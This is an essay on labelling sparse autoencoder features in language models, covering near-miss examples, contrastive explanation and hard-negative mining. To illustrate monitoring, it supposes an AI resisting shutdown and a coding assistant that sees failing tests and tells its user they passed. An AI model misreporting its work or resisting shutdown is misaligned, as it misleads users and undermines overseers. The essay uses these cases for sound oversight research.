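# Near-miss examples and the boundaries of neural feature explanations

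## What a feature label claims, and three boundaries it can miss

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it reads, it passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They usually study features, which are directions or units inside the network whose activity they treat as a single measurable signal. One feature may respond to words about mathematics and another to misspellings, and each stays inactive on nearly everything else. A single model can yield hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers have other language models write a short, plain-language explanation of each one, called its label.

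Labels usually come from activating examples, which are texts on which the feature's activation exceeds a chosen threshold. These texts show what belongs to the pattern but give little information about where it ends. Near-misses, which are inputs that closely resemble the activating examples but do not activate the feature, could provide that information. Experiments can show whether near-misses make labels more accurate. Even an accurate label may not help anyone oversee an AI system, because the feature may not respond to what the overseer has in mind.

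### Features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers first tried to label single neurons. Most neurons respond in several largely unrelated contexts, so a short label tends to be wrong for some of them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, give this as the reason for turning to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features out of many thousands.

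Let x be the list of numbers the model holds at one layer while processing one token (a word or a piece of a word). An encoder first rewrites x as f = ReLU(Ex + b). Training sets the matrix E and the vector b, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list f is much longer than x, and each of its entries is the activation of one feature. A decoder then approximates x from f alone, as x̂ = Df + c. Each column of D is one feature's direction in the model's internal space, so x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation, plus the constant c. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), f usually has 16,384 to 262,144 entries, and typically fewer than 1% of them are above zero for any one input.

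Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic training loss as ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of adjustable weight λ on the total activation. In their own SAEs, they drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations, setting the rest to zero. They used this method to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Neither version includes a term for human concepts. Researchers hope that allowing only a few active features per token will produce features that people recognise. It often does, but the boundary of a feature depends on training and may not match the boundary of the concept.

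### From activations to a label

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of what texts that activated a neuron in GPT-2 had in common. This procedure has since become standard for both neurons and SAE features, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). Paulo and colleagues built an open-source version of it.

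They first ran 10 million tokens of a public text collection through the model, in chunks of 256 tokens, and recorded the activations. Even with that much text, many features rarely fired in an SAE built for Google's Gemma 2 9b, which had about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 30% of a layer's features fired no more than 200 times, including 15% that never fired.

The explainer, the language model that writes the label, then received 40 activating examples for each feature. Each example was 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens and their activation strengths marked. A million labels cost about $200 this way.

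In the last step, another language model, the scorer, received the label and a mixture of texts and had to pick out those on which the feature fires. The detection score measures how accurately it sorts them. In one of the paper's illustrations, the label concerns positions in American football, in particular the tight end, and the scorer has to tell a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski from one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The scorer could hardly get this wrong even if the label were just "sport", so the score depends on which non-activating texts it has to reject.

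Kim and colleagues object that language models both write and grade the explanations, with no reference explanation to check either step against. That is true of an explanation's wording, but anyone who can run the network can check the behaviour it describes by feeding the network a text and seeing whether the feature fired or stayed off. This check doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

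### The label as a classifier

A label such as "plural nouns" can be false only if we have a convention for reading it as a claim. Paulo and colleagues read a label as a binary classifier, a rule that sorts texts into activating and non-activating. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses a strict version of this reading, in which the neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that refer to the concept in the label. Reading labels this way ignores how strongly a feature fires. Paulo and colleagues think the loss is small for SAE features, because activating texts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts, so most of what there is to predict is whether the feature fires at all. Even the most confident of Bills and colleagues' GPT-2 labels had high error rates by the "all and only" standard.

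The "all" and "only" parts of a label's claim can fail separately, so they need two measures. Let A be the set of inputs that activate the feature and L the set that match the label. Precision, |A ∩ L| / |L|, is the share of matching inputs that activate the feature. Recall, |A ∩ L| / |A|, is the share of activating inputs that match the label.

The field's stock example is a neuron, not an SAE feature, that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". Leo Gao found it while working with Bills and colleagues, and he was also the first of them to notice that the automatic explanations were overly broad. The label "the word stop" is too broad because it also covers "bus stop", while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "can't stop". In a hypothetical sample of text, "stop" appears 1,000 times, 40 of them after "don't" and 20 after "can't", and the neuron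 fires on exactly those 60. The broad label has a recall of 100% but a precision of 6%, while the narrow one has a precision of 100% but a recall of 67%.

Bills and colleagues had a scorer predict an activation for every token, rather than sort texts, and scored each label by the correlation between predicted and real activations. In a 2024 post on its labelling software, the research group EleutherAI pointed out that a scorer can predict that a feature activates on "stop" in every context and still reach a high correlation. Gao and colleagues expected this kind of failure to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. One reason it had gone uncorrected, they said, was that precision was extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator.

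### What activating examples leave open

Suppose an explainer sees ten texts that activate a feature, all ending in "don't stop". The labels "stop after don't", "stop after a negated verb", "the word stop" and "English prose" each fit all ten, so an explainer that answers "the word stop" has not misread its evidence. An eleventh activating text ending in "can't stop" would rule out the narrowest label, but no activating example could rule out the broadest, because any text that fits a narrow label also fits the broader ones. Explainers avoid answering "English prose" because they tend to name whatever is striking in the examples, which is sensible but doesn't show where the feature stops firing.

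Much early work made labels worse by showing the explainer only the texts with the highest activations. EleutherAI found that these labels were narrow and missed how the feature behaves on the rest of its range, while examples drawn evenly from the whole range gave labels that worked better on weak activations. Paulo and colleagues found the same, but also that examples taken from each tenth of the activation range sometimes produced labels too broad to be meaningful. This is roughly what one would expect, since varied activating examples broaden the label and the explainer has no non-activating texts to help narrow it.

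A recent set-up gives the explainer weakly activating examples as well as strong ones, but still no texts on which the feature is inactive. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer receives up to ten of the strongest examples for each feature and five more from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. Inactive texts are used only after the labels are written, when a second model tests them. The test includes up to 50 random inactive texts and up to 50 "harder negatives", on which a feature with a similar direction fires.

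### Winston's arches

The near-miss comes from a much older kind of machine learning. Patrick Winston introduced it in his 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, with a program that learned what counts as an arch from scenes of toy blocks. He taught the method forty years later in *Lecture 15* of an MIT course.

The program represents each scene as a network of relations. In the first arch, two upright blocks support a third that lies across them. From this arch alone, the program cannot tell which relations matter. The teacher then shows the same blocks with the top one off its supports and says that this is not an arch. The two networks differ in one kind of relation, so the program changes "support" to "must support". Next, the teacher puts the top block back, pushes the uprights together, and says that this is not an arch either. There is again one difference,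 so the program adds "must not touch". If the teacher then shows an arch with a red top where the first had a white one, the program learns that the top may be either colour. In Winston's scheme, examples always make the description more general, and near-misses always make it more specific. The same asymmetry explains why ten activating texts do not rule out the label "English prose".

When a learner is shown an arbitrary object that isn't an arch, many differences could disqualify it. A ball, for example, differs from an arch in its shape, number of parts, and lack of support, among other things. With n differences, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of disqualifying ones, which is 31 for five differences but only one for a single difference. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) similarly says that having few differences, ideally one, simplified the search for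 the conditions that membership requires.

The same holds for words. Suppose a neuron activates on "I can't stop". If it is inactive on "the bus stop", the labels "stop as a verb" and "stop after a negation" both remain possible, because that phrase has neither the verb nor a negation. "I must stop" has the verb but no negation, so if the neuron is inactive there too, that rules out "stop as a verb".

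Winston's teacher knew how the program represented the blocks, so he could be sure that his near-miss differed from the model in only one respect. Nobody labelling a feature has this advantage. The 2015 paper lists the reliance on a teacher with such knowledge among the system's limitations, along with the need for a teacher to mark the near-misses. Marking is easy for features, because running a text through the network shows whether the feature activates. Ensuring a single difference is hard, because two sentences that differ by one word for a reader may differ in many ways inside the network. An explainer that attributes the feature's inactivity to the missing negation is therefore guessing, though often well.

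### Where the feature fires, where the words apply, and what the overseer cares about

Relying on a feature label involves three boundaries. The firing boundary separates texts on which the feature's activation passes the threshold from texts on which it does not. The label boundary separates texts that fit the label's wording from those that do not. The concept boundary encloses whatever the overseer, the person or team using the label to monitor a model, wants to detect.

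The firing boundary can be measured, but someone has to choose the activation threshold. A text that activates the feature weakly is an activating example under a low threshold and may be a near-miss under a higher one. The choice matters because weak activations tend to be less related to the feature's apparent meaning, as EleutherAI observed.

The label boundary depends on how readers interpret the words, including what they take the words to exclude, which philosophers call the contrast class. Short labels leave much of this open to interpretation. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, re-examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand, using about three words per label on average. The label "plural nouns" occurs on 101 of them, and 82.1% of the features share their label with at least one other. The experts knew that the words did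 not quite fit, because they noted that some "plural nouns" features fire in algebra contexts, others in scientific ones, and others mainly on the objects of prepositions. The 82.1% is probably too high for features in general, because many features in this collection come from the same area of grammar. McCann expects automatically labelled features to share labels at least as often, but has not tested this.

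For the concept boundary, suppose an overseer wants a warning when a system resists being switched off, and finds the "don't stop" neuron labeled "refusing to stop". Adding some near-misses changes the label to "the word stop after don't or can't", which is accurate. But no rewording can make the neuron a detector of resistance, because it fires on "I can't stop laughing" and stays inactive on "I will keep running whatever you do".

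Near-misses can therefore move the label boundary towards the firing boundary. An explainer shown a text that fits its draft label but doesn't activate the feature can narrow the label to exclude it. But when OpenAI announced the work of Bills and colleagues, it acknowledged that some neurons may represent concepts humans have no words for. For such a neuron, each new near-miss may only add another exception to the label. Near-misses cannot move the firing boundary towards the concept boundary, because showing texts to an explainer changes only the label. The weights of the model and the SAE stay the same, so the feature fires on the same texts as before.

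Mismatches between where a feature fires and the concept it appears to follow are common enough to have names. In feature absorption, a feature appears to follow a concept but fails to fire on arbitrary exceptions, where another feature fires instead. Kim and colleagues extend the idea to what they call incoherent splitting, where two features divide a concept in a way that no person could state. Their example is a pair of features that each fire on an arbitrary part of mathematical vocabulary. Each looks sensible by itself, so testing one feature at a time will not expose the split. A near-miss might prompt the explainer to write "mathematical terms, except algebra". That would be a better label, but anyone using the feature to find mathematics would still miss the algebra.

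Sometimes a feature's firing boundary doesn't reveal what the feature does. EleutherAI examined a feature in the open model Pythia that fires on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern. The feature makes the model more likely to produce "she" and "her" next. The label "function words and punctuation" would describe the activating texts fairly well, but it would give someone checking the model for gender bias no reason to examine the feature further.

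Kim and colleagues sort failures by where they arise, and the remedy depends on the source. If the explainer has overlooked a pattern in the activating texts, a more specific prompt and a new label may be enough. If the feature itself divides a concept arbitrarily, they recommend retraining the SAE. An overseer might also look for another feature or change the threshold. Near-misses can show that a fix is needed, though they don't provide one. For example, the label "the word stop after don't or can't" will show an overseer that the feature is not the alarm they wanted, which they would not see from the label "refusing to stop".

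## Deciding which contrast the label must answer

To learn where a feature stops firing, an explainer needs texts on which the feature is inactive, and nearly every text qualifies. A pancake recipe and a sentence that differs by one word from an activating example both qualify, but they would lead to very different labels, so someone has to choose between them. Philosophers faced much the same difficulty in the 1970s and 1980s, when they asked what makes a good answer to a "why" question. Many concluded that such a question is incomplete until we know its foil, the alternative that the questioner contrasts with the fact being explained.

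### One question, several contrasts

Fred Dretske opened the subject in 1972 with his work on contrastive statements. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), credits him with noticing that the same words can express different questions, depending on the contrast the speaker has in mind. The best-known example comes from Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981). In the anecdote, which the blog post *50 words for snow* calls apocryphal, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robs at all rather than living honestly.

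A label can fail to answer its reader's question in the same way. Suppose a feature fires on stories about con men, and the explainer has compared those stories only with random texts, such as recipes. It writes "deception", which fairly explains why the feature fires on the stories rather than on the recipes. An overseer who reads the label will probably assume that the feature separates lies from honest statements, but the explainer never examined that contrast.

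Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, built a theory on such cases. His example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The question may be why Adam, rather than someone else, ate it, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the question about handing it back but doesn't explain his choice of fruit.

Van Fraassen defines a why-question as a triple, ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the fact to be explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P, and its other members are the foils. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the questioner wants. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is true and stands in the relation R to P and X.

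The relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer, is easy to overlook. Asked why blood circulates, one person may answer that the heart pumps it and another that the tissues need oxygen. A feature can likewise be explained by what activates it or by what it does. Most labels describe what in a text activates the feature, but for the Pythia feature that promotes "she" and "her", it is more useful to describe its effect on the output. Near-misses help identify what activates a feature but provide no information about its effects.

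In van Fraassen's account, a why-question also presupposes that the topic is true and that all the foils are false. Asking why Peter rather than Paul has a disease makes no sense if they both have it. Likewise, nobody can explain why a feature fires on lies rather than on fiction about liars if it fires on both. The right response is to correct the question, which is a good reason to run every proposed foil through the network before asking an explainer to account for the contrast.

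### Lipton's difference condition

Van Fraassen's three-part definition identifies the question but doesn't include a method for answering it. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton proposes that to explain why E happened rather than F, we must cite a cause of E that has no counterpart in the case of F. He takes the idea from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't.

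His main example concerns paresis, a brain disease that develops in a small share of people with untreated syphilis. Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Untreated syphilis caused Smith's paresis. If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his illness but no longer explains the contrast. Van Fraassen gets the same result by changing the comparison group. When a mother asks why one of her sons has paresis and his brothers don't, "he had untreated syphilis" is a good answer. The same answer doesn't help someone who has just learned that every member of the son's country club had untreated syphilis and asks why he has paresis when the other members don't.

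David Lewis suggested a slightly different test, which requires a cause of E that would not have caused F if F had happened. Lipton objects that this test is too easy to pass. Smith's syphilis could never have given Jones paresis, so it passes Lewis's test even if both men had syphilis.

The label "the word stop" has the same problem for the "don't stop" neuron. The word may well help activate the neuron, but it also appears in "the bus stop", so it cannot explain the contrast between the two phrases.

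Lipton also explains why close foils are useful. When we ask why Smith has paresis without comparing him to anyone, we are asking how his past would have been different if he had stayed healthy, and there are too many possibilities. Comparing him with Jones limits us to the differences between their histories and holds every similarity fixed, including those nobody has noticed. Ideally, we would compare Smith with himself in a world where he never fell ill, but no one can observe that world, so we use Jones instead. Interpretability researchers can get closer to the ideal because they can change one word of a text, run the same network again and see whether the feature still fires.

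Real cases seldom differ in only one causal respect, and Lipton leaves open how to weigh differences that work together or against each other. Winston's teacher avoided this problem by building the near-miss himself.

### Do contrasts reduce to ordinary explanations?

Some philosophers think that the foil adds nothing fundamental. In 1988, Dennis Temple argued that "P rather than Q" means only "P and not Q". On his view, to explain why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, we explain why he ate it and, separately, why he didn't throw it away. In 1987, David-Hillel Ruben took it to mean that P happened and prevented Q, though he later allowed other connections between the two. On either view, a full account of why a feature fires would answer every contrast, so there would be less need to choose foils in advance.

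Prevention doesn't fit the medical example, because Smith's paresis didn't keep Jones from getting it too. Lipton's broader reply is that a good explanation can fail when only the foil changes. If the sprinter Johnson took steroids, the steroids explain why he won rather than Christie, who took none, but not why he won rather than Williams, who also took them. If we explained Johnson's victory and added that it ruled out anyone else's, we would give the same answer for both rivals.

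Lipton also argues that explaining a contrast does not always include explaining the fact itself, an argument Gijsbers (2017) examines at length in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all, so a contrast can be easier to explain than the plain fact. Gijsbers adds the example of a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and says that fire would hurt more. His answer explains why he uses a knife rather than fire, but not why he stabs himself.

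Gijsbers finds a reply for the other side in the work of Christopher Hitchcock. If we assume that Lipton saw one of the two plays, his taste is enough to explain which one. Gijsbers concludes that contrastive explanations are fragments of a fuller explanation, which people approach by adding contrasts but never complete. This seems right, and it suggests treating a label as assembled from many contrasts. The account doesn't fit labels exactly, because Gijsbers considers only alternatives that exclude each other, such as Jones being ill or healthy. Two texts can both activate a feature, so comparing them is more like comparing Smith with Jones.

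### Does anything count as an explanation?

Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a more damaging objection in 1987. They argued that van Fraassen places no limits on the relevance relation R, so almost anything can explain almost anything. For any two true statements A and B, we can let the contrast class contain B and its denial, and define R to hold only between A and the pair made up of the topic B and this contrast class. A is then relevant by definition, and "because A" is the only direct answer to "why B?"

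In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), Salmon gives the example of someone asking why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year or not that year at all, with the influence of the stars as the relevance relation R. The answer is a true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth, from which an astrological theory derives the date of his death. Van Fraassen grades answers by how probable they are, how strongly they favour the topic over the foils, and how they compare with other answers. According to Salmon, the astrological answer scores highest on all three.

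Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that Kitcher and Salmon misread the theory. Van Fraassen had written that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", so he would reject the astrological question before anyone evaluated an answer. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, likewise thinks the charge misunderstands the role of context. The reply works for the Kennedy case, but only because accepted science excludes astrology, and van Fraassen's formal definition still doesn't restrict the relevance relation R.

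People who label features have much less established science to rely on. Countless properties will separate any ten activating texts from ten inactive ones, including accidents such as the number of letters in each text. Whoever commissions a label therefore has to say what counts as an answer. A reasonable requirement is that the label name a property readers can recognise in new texts, and that adding or removing this property tends to switch the feature on or off. Kitcher takes a similar view of the general problem. He considers van Fraassen's framework a real contribution but thinks it needs a separate account of which relevance relations are genuine.

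### Contrastive explanation in AI

Miller (2017) complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* brought this literature to them by surveying more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The first of his four main findings was that people ask why P happened instead of Q. Another was that they rarely expect a complete cause and are content with one or two selected from very many.

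*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) applies the idea to programs that classify text. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is an acceptable explanation if the alternative was not drinking, but not if it was drinking tea. For a classifier, the foil is another class that it could have chosen, and the paper calls choosing this foil "non-trivial". A classifier with ten classes has only nine possible foils for each decision. A feature has no such list, because the alternative to firing is not firing, which can happen on an unlimited number of texts.

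Miller's survey supports contrastive labels less directly than it may seem, because he concentrated on everyday explanations of particular facts and gave less attention to general relationships. Why a feature fired on one sentence is a question about a particular fact, while a label is a general claim about how the feature responds to any text.

### From one pair to a whole class

Suppose a feature fires on "He knew the brakes had failed and told the buyer they were fine" but not on "He believed the brakes were fine and told the buyer they were fine". Suppose further edits confirm that it fires on the first sentence rather than the second because the man in the first knows about the fault.

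An explainer might turn this answer into the label "someone knows about a fault". That label also covers "He knew the brakes had failed and told the buyer so", on which the feature may well be inactive. The answer left out the false assurance because both of the original sentences contain one. The foil made the question answerable by holding the similarities fixed, as Lipton describes. But a label applies beyond one pair, so it has to state whatever the pair had in common. The label may also be too narrow. If the feature also fires on forged signatures, this pair would not reveal it.

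A label is too broad if it matches some texts that don't activate the feature, and only a foil from among those texts can expose the error. A good set of foils therefore contains at least one such text for every overly broad label that someone might seriously propose. Activating examples expose labels that are too narrow, so the collection also needs, for each of those labels, activating texts that the label leaves out.

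This is easiest when the boundary depends on several conditions that must all hold. Suppose the feature fires exactly when a statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker wants the listener to believe it. The right foils are three texts, each of which fails one condition and meets the other two. In the text that fails only the first condition, the speaker tries to lie but is wrong about the facts and so says something true. Together, the three texts eliminate all seven labels that omit at least one condition, because each of those labels fits at least one of the texts. Foils that fail all three conditions would eliminate only the label that covers every text.

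A finite set of foils can settle the choice only among the labels that people have thought of, so it is important to think of them early. The set cannot rule out every conceivable label, because two labels may agree on all the texts tested and disagree on the next one.

### Four foils for a deception label

Before collecting any data, the overseer should write down the foils that the label must exclude. For example, an overseer may want to know when a coding assistant deceives its users. In a typical case, the assistant sees that its tests failed and tells the user they all passed. Someone has found a feature that fires on this exchange and proposes the label "deception". The overseer lists four foils.

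| Foil | Example | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction about liars | A short story about a mechanic who sells a car with brakes he knows have failed | A real person whom the lie could mislead |
| Report of someone else's lie | The assistant accurately summarises a news story about an executive who lied to auditors | A false statement by the assistant |
| Honest mistake | The test log wrongly reports that everything passed, and the assistant repeats this | Knowledge that the statement is false |
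| Requested role-play | The user asks the assistant to play a con artist, and it offers to sell them a bridge | An intention that the user believe it |

Each of the four foils may or may not activate the feature, which gives 16 possible results. If none of them does, "the assistant tells its user something it knows to be false" is a sensible draft label. If all except the honest mistake do, a better label is "lying, whether real, fictional, reported or acted". The foils reflect the overseer's concept, and only testing them on the network can show whether the feature fires along the same boundary.

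Some of the four foils are more informative than others. The honest mistake comes closest to differing from the lie in only one respect. The short story has a different speaker, an imaginary victim and a literary style, so if the feature is inactive on it, the overseer won't know which of these differences mattered. A fictional test log in which a made-up assistant lies to a made-up user would be a much closer foil.

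Writing the list first also affects what data to collect. The lie and the honest mistake can both end with "All tests passed" and differ only in the log further up. The 32-token excerpts that Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer could easily cut off the log. The explainer would then receive two identical passages, only one of which activates the feature, with nothing in the text to explain the difference.

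Settling on one contrast too soon is also risky. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* reports that, in a study of 340 adults, committing to a particular contrast made it harder to discover other patterns that predicted the same outcome. Language models may behave differently from people, but the result is a reason to list several kinds of foil and expect to add more. For example, the four foils don't include sarcasm or a surprise party.

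The list of foils should be kept with the label. Van Fraassen observes that speakers usually leave the contrast class unstated because everyone in the conversation knows what it is. Someone who looks up "deception" in a database of features doesn't have that context. If the entry records the four foils and whether the feature fired on each, the reader can see which contrasts the label answers.

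## Finding near-misses

A list of foils gives the kinds of text that a label should exclude, but someone still has to find or write texts of each kind. Random sampling rarely helps. Ten million tokens make 312,500 excerpts of 32 tokens each, and if a feature fires in 200 of them, nearly all of the other 312,300 look nothing like the activating texts. The search has to look for texts similar to the activating ones instead. A near-miss shows that whatever it shares with the activating texts is not enough to activate the feature, so near-misses that share the topic rule out different labels from those that share a word.

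### Searching by meaning or by words

EleutherAI's labelling library, *Delphi*, takes near-misses from the same collection of text as the activating examples. An embedding model turns each activating and inactive excerpt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Delphi then uses the similarity-search software FAISS to find the inactive excerpts whose embeddings are closest to those of the activating ones. It can store the embeddings for later runs, so most of the computation happens only once.

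This search holds the topic and general sense of a text roughly constant. For the "don't stop" neuron it might return "I couldn't quit", which rules out the label "being unable to stop doing something". It would probably miss "the bus stop", which shares a word with the activating texts but not their meaning. BM25, the standard older search method, has the opposite bias because it ranks texts by the words they share with a query. *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes the negatives BM25 finds as biased towards exact term matching. This bias is a drawback when training a search engine, but it is useful for this neuron because "the bus stop" is the kind of text that rules out the label "the word stop". BM25 also takes little compute, so it makes sense to run both searches.

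Neither search works well if the feature responds to a small detail. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, used an embedding model to judge whether a text belongs with a feature's activating examples. Its scores correlated at only 0.42 with human results on a similar task, but at 0.78 after further training on about 300 features. They suspect that ordinary embedding models cannot interpret the marks around the activating tokens. If a feature fires on the comma before a quotation, and its activating texts happen to be about sailing, a search without this further training may return more texts about sailing. Those texts would show only that the feature isn't about sailing.

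### Borrowing texts from similar features

The SAE's decoder provides a measure of similarity between two features, the cosine of the angle between their directions. Large SAEs often split a broad feature into several narrow ones, which may have similar directions. In 2024, EleutherAI used this measure to find counterexamples by taking the texts that most strongly activated the ten features closest to the one under study.

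These texts share something that the SAE represents as related, whether or not a reader would notice it. The search takes little compute because the texts and activations are already stored. But the encoder determines when a feature fires, so two features with similar decoder directions may respond to quite different texts.

The opposite problem is that a text that activates the neighbouring feature may also activate the original one, in which case it isn't a near-miss. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that SAE features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2b fire together in clusters, especially in small SAEs. EleutherAI did not filter out texts that activated both features, so some of its "counterexamples" may have been activating examples. The "harder negatives" in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoid this problem because the original feature is inactive on all of them. Scorers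 were still worse at rejecting them than random texts. For randomly chosen features, the probability that a scorer rated an activating text above an inactive one was 0.70–0.83 with random texts and 0.64–0.71 with harder negatives, where 0.5 is chance.

### Editing a text

The closest near-miss is often an activating text with one word changed. Testing an edit is quick, so most of the work is deciding what to change. Many edits will leave the feature active, and some will produce sentences so odd that the model's response to them means little.

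EleutherAI proposed two ways to automate the edits. One replaces the activating tokens with synonyms that don't activate the feature, which would show whether the label should name a meaning or particular words. The other rewrites the surrounding text using a masked language model, which fills in blanks, to test how much the feature depends on context.

EleutherAI also tried a cruder edit, placing an activating token among 19 random ones. If the feature still fires, it doesn't need the original context. If it doesn't fire, the token alone is not enough, but this test doesn't show what else is needed.

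*From Input to Output* (2026) describes a more systematic method, which tries different tokens in a short, fixed template. For one feature, the public database Neuronpedia held 45 activating examples, most containing the English word "the". A scan of the whole vocabulary found 22 activating tokens, none of which appeared in those examples. They included "inthe" and the Italian words "nel", "nella" and "nei", which all mean "in the". Together with related words in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, they suggest that the feature responds to expressions of location in many languages.

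The scan was meant to find missing activating examples, but it also yields a huge number of near-misses, because every token that leaves the feature inactive appears in the same context as the tokens that activate it. The method is little help with features that need a paragraph of context, such as one that separates a lie from an honest mistake.

### Asking a model to write them

A language model can write near-misses for foils that are rare in ordinary text, such as a coding assistant that honestly repeats a false test log. A researcher can tell the model what to keep constant, and each text costs very little to generate. Someone then has to run the text through the network to see whether the feature fires, and read it to check that it fits the foil. EleutherAI warned in 2024 that models were not good at writing texts that almost contain a concept. This is probably less of a problem with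 current models, but it is still a good reason to read the texts they write.

An easier method is to ask a language model for texts that fit a draft label and keep those that do not activate the feature. These may be the near-misses a researcher needs. EleutherAI found that a significant fraction of its labels led the model to write texts that did not activate the feature.

Some of these failures have trivial causes, however. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* includes eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 but which fired on none of the model-written texts. Three of them may have failed to fire because the texts began with the words meant to activate them. An explainer shown those texts might look for a difference in meaning when the real difference was the position of the words.

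Other candidates unexpectedly activate the feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), a feature with strong activations on step-by-step reasoning also activated strongly on a sentence about a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle. Such texts are not near-misses, but they are valuable as activating examples because they can rule out a label, in this case "reasoning".

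### Looking near the threshold

Near-misses can also come from texts that weakly activate the feature. Sorting texts by activation finds these with no extra work, and raising the threshold for counting a text as active would make them candidates for near-misses. But these texts are selected only by activation level, so they may not visibly resemble strongly activating ones. A text without that resemblance would count as inactive under the higher threshold, but it would not be a near-miss.

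If the SAE uses ReLU, researchers can also rank texts by the negative values that ReLU sets to zero. A text with a value of −0.1 came closer to activating the feature than one with a value of −5. This ranking uses the network's own measure of closeness, which neither a reader nor an embedding model can supply. Researchers should still check the ranking against the texts, because the SAE's training loss does not depend on how far below zero a value falls.

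### Hard-negative mining

Computer vision researchers had the same problem in the 1990s. To train a face detector, they needed images without faces, and almost every patch of every photograph qualifies. Sung and Poggio (1994) used a method known as bootstrapping in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, and Rowley, Baluja and Kanade adopted it in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*. As training progressed, they added the detector's false detections to the training set as examples of non-faces, so they didn't have to choose by hand a set of images that represented everything that isn't a face.

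Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues applied the idea to detectors that recognise an object by its parts, such as the wheels of a car. They added negatives that the detector got wrong and removed those it easily rejected, which kept the training set small. Negatives that the current model is likely to get wrong became known as hard negatives.

Hard negatives are texts the model gets wrong, and they don't always resemble the activating examples as near-misses do. Suppose the draft label is "the word stop" and one activating example is "I can't stop laughing". A bus timetable containing the word "stop" is a hard negative for this label, although it looks nothing like that example. "I couldn't quit laughing" is a near-miss, but the label already excludes it. Searching only for texts that resemble the activating examples can therefore miss the label's worst errors.

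Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, turned the choice of negatives into a formula. They worked on contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Let x be the item under consideration, called the anchor, and let f(x) be its position in the network's embedding space. The method samples a candidate negative x⁻ with probability

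q(x⁻) ∝ e^(β f(x)·f(x⁻)) p(x⁻),

restricted to items whose true class differs from that of x. Here p(x⁻) is how often the candidate occurs in the data, and f(x)·f(x⁻) measures its similarity to the anchor. The parameter β, which is zero or more, sets how strongly the sampling favours similar items.

At β = 0, similarity does not affect the sampling. Suppose the positions have length one, and two equally common candidates have similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the anchor. The more similar candidate is e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely to be chosen at β = 1, and about 3,000 times as likely at β = 10. As β grows without limit, the sampling concentrates on the most similar candidates of a different class.

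Moderate values of β worked well. On the image collection tinyImageNet, accuracy rose from 53.4% with ordinary sampling to 57.0% at β = 1. On another collection, STL10, the method needed 60 passes through the data to match the result of ordinary sampling after 400.

### When negatives are too hard

The hardest negatives can destabilise training. FaceNet, a face-recognition system from 2015, learned from sets of three photographs: an anchor, another photograph of the same person, and one of a stranger. Always choosing the stranger most similar to the anchor could make the network give every face the same output early in training. Its developers instead used semi-hard negatives, which were photographs of strangers that the network already placed slightly farther from the anchor than the matching photograph.

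*Towards Better Understanding of Contrastive Sentence Representation Learning* (2024) offers a partial explanation for this sensitivity. In its simulations with 127 negatives at a time, the hardest negative came to dominate the gradient, which determines how the network's weights change. A single badly chosen negative can then outweigh all the others.

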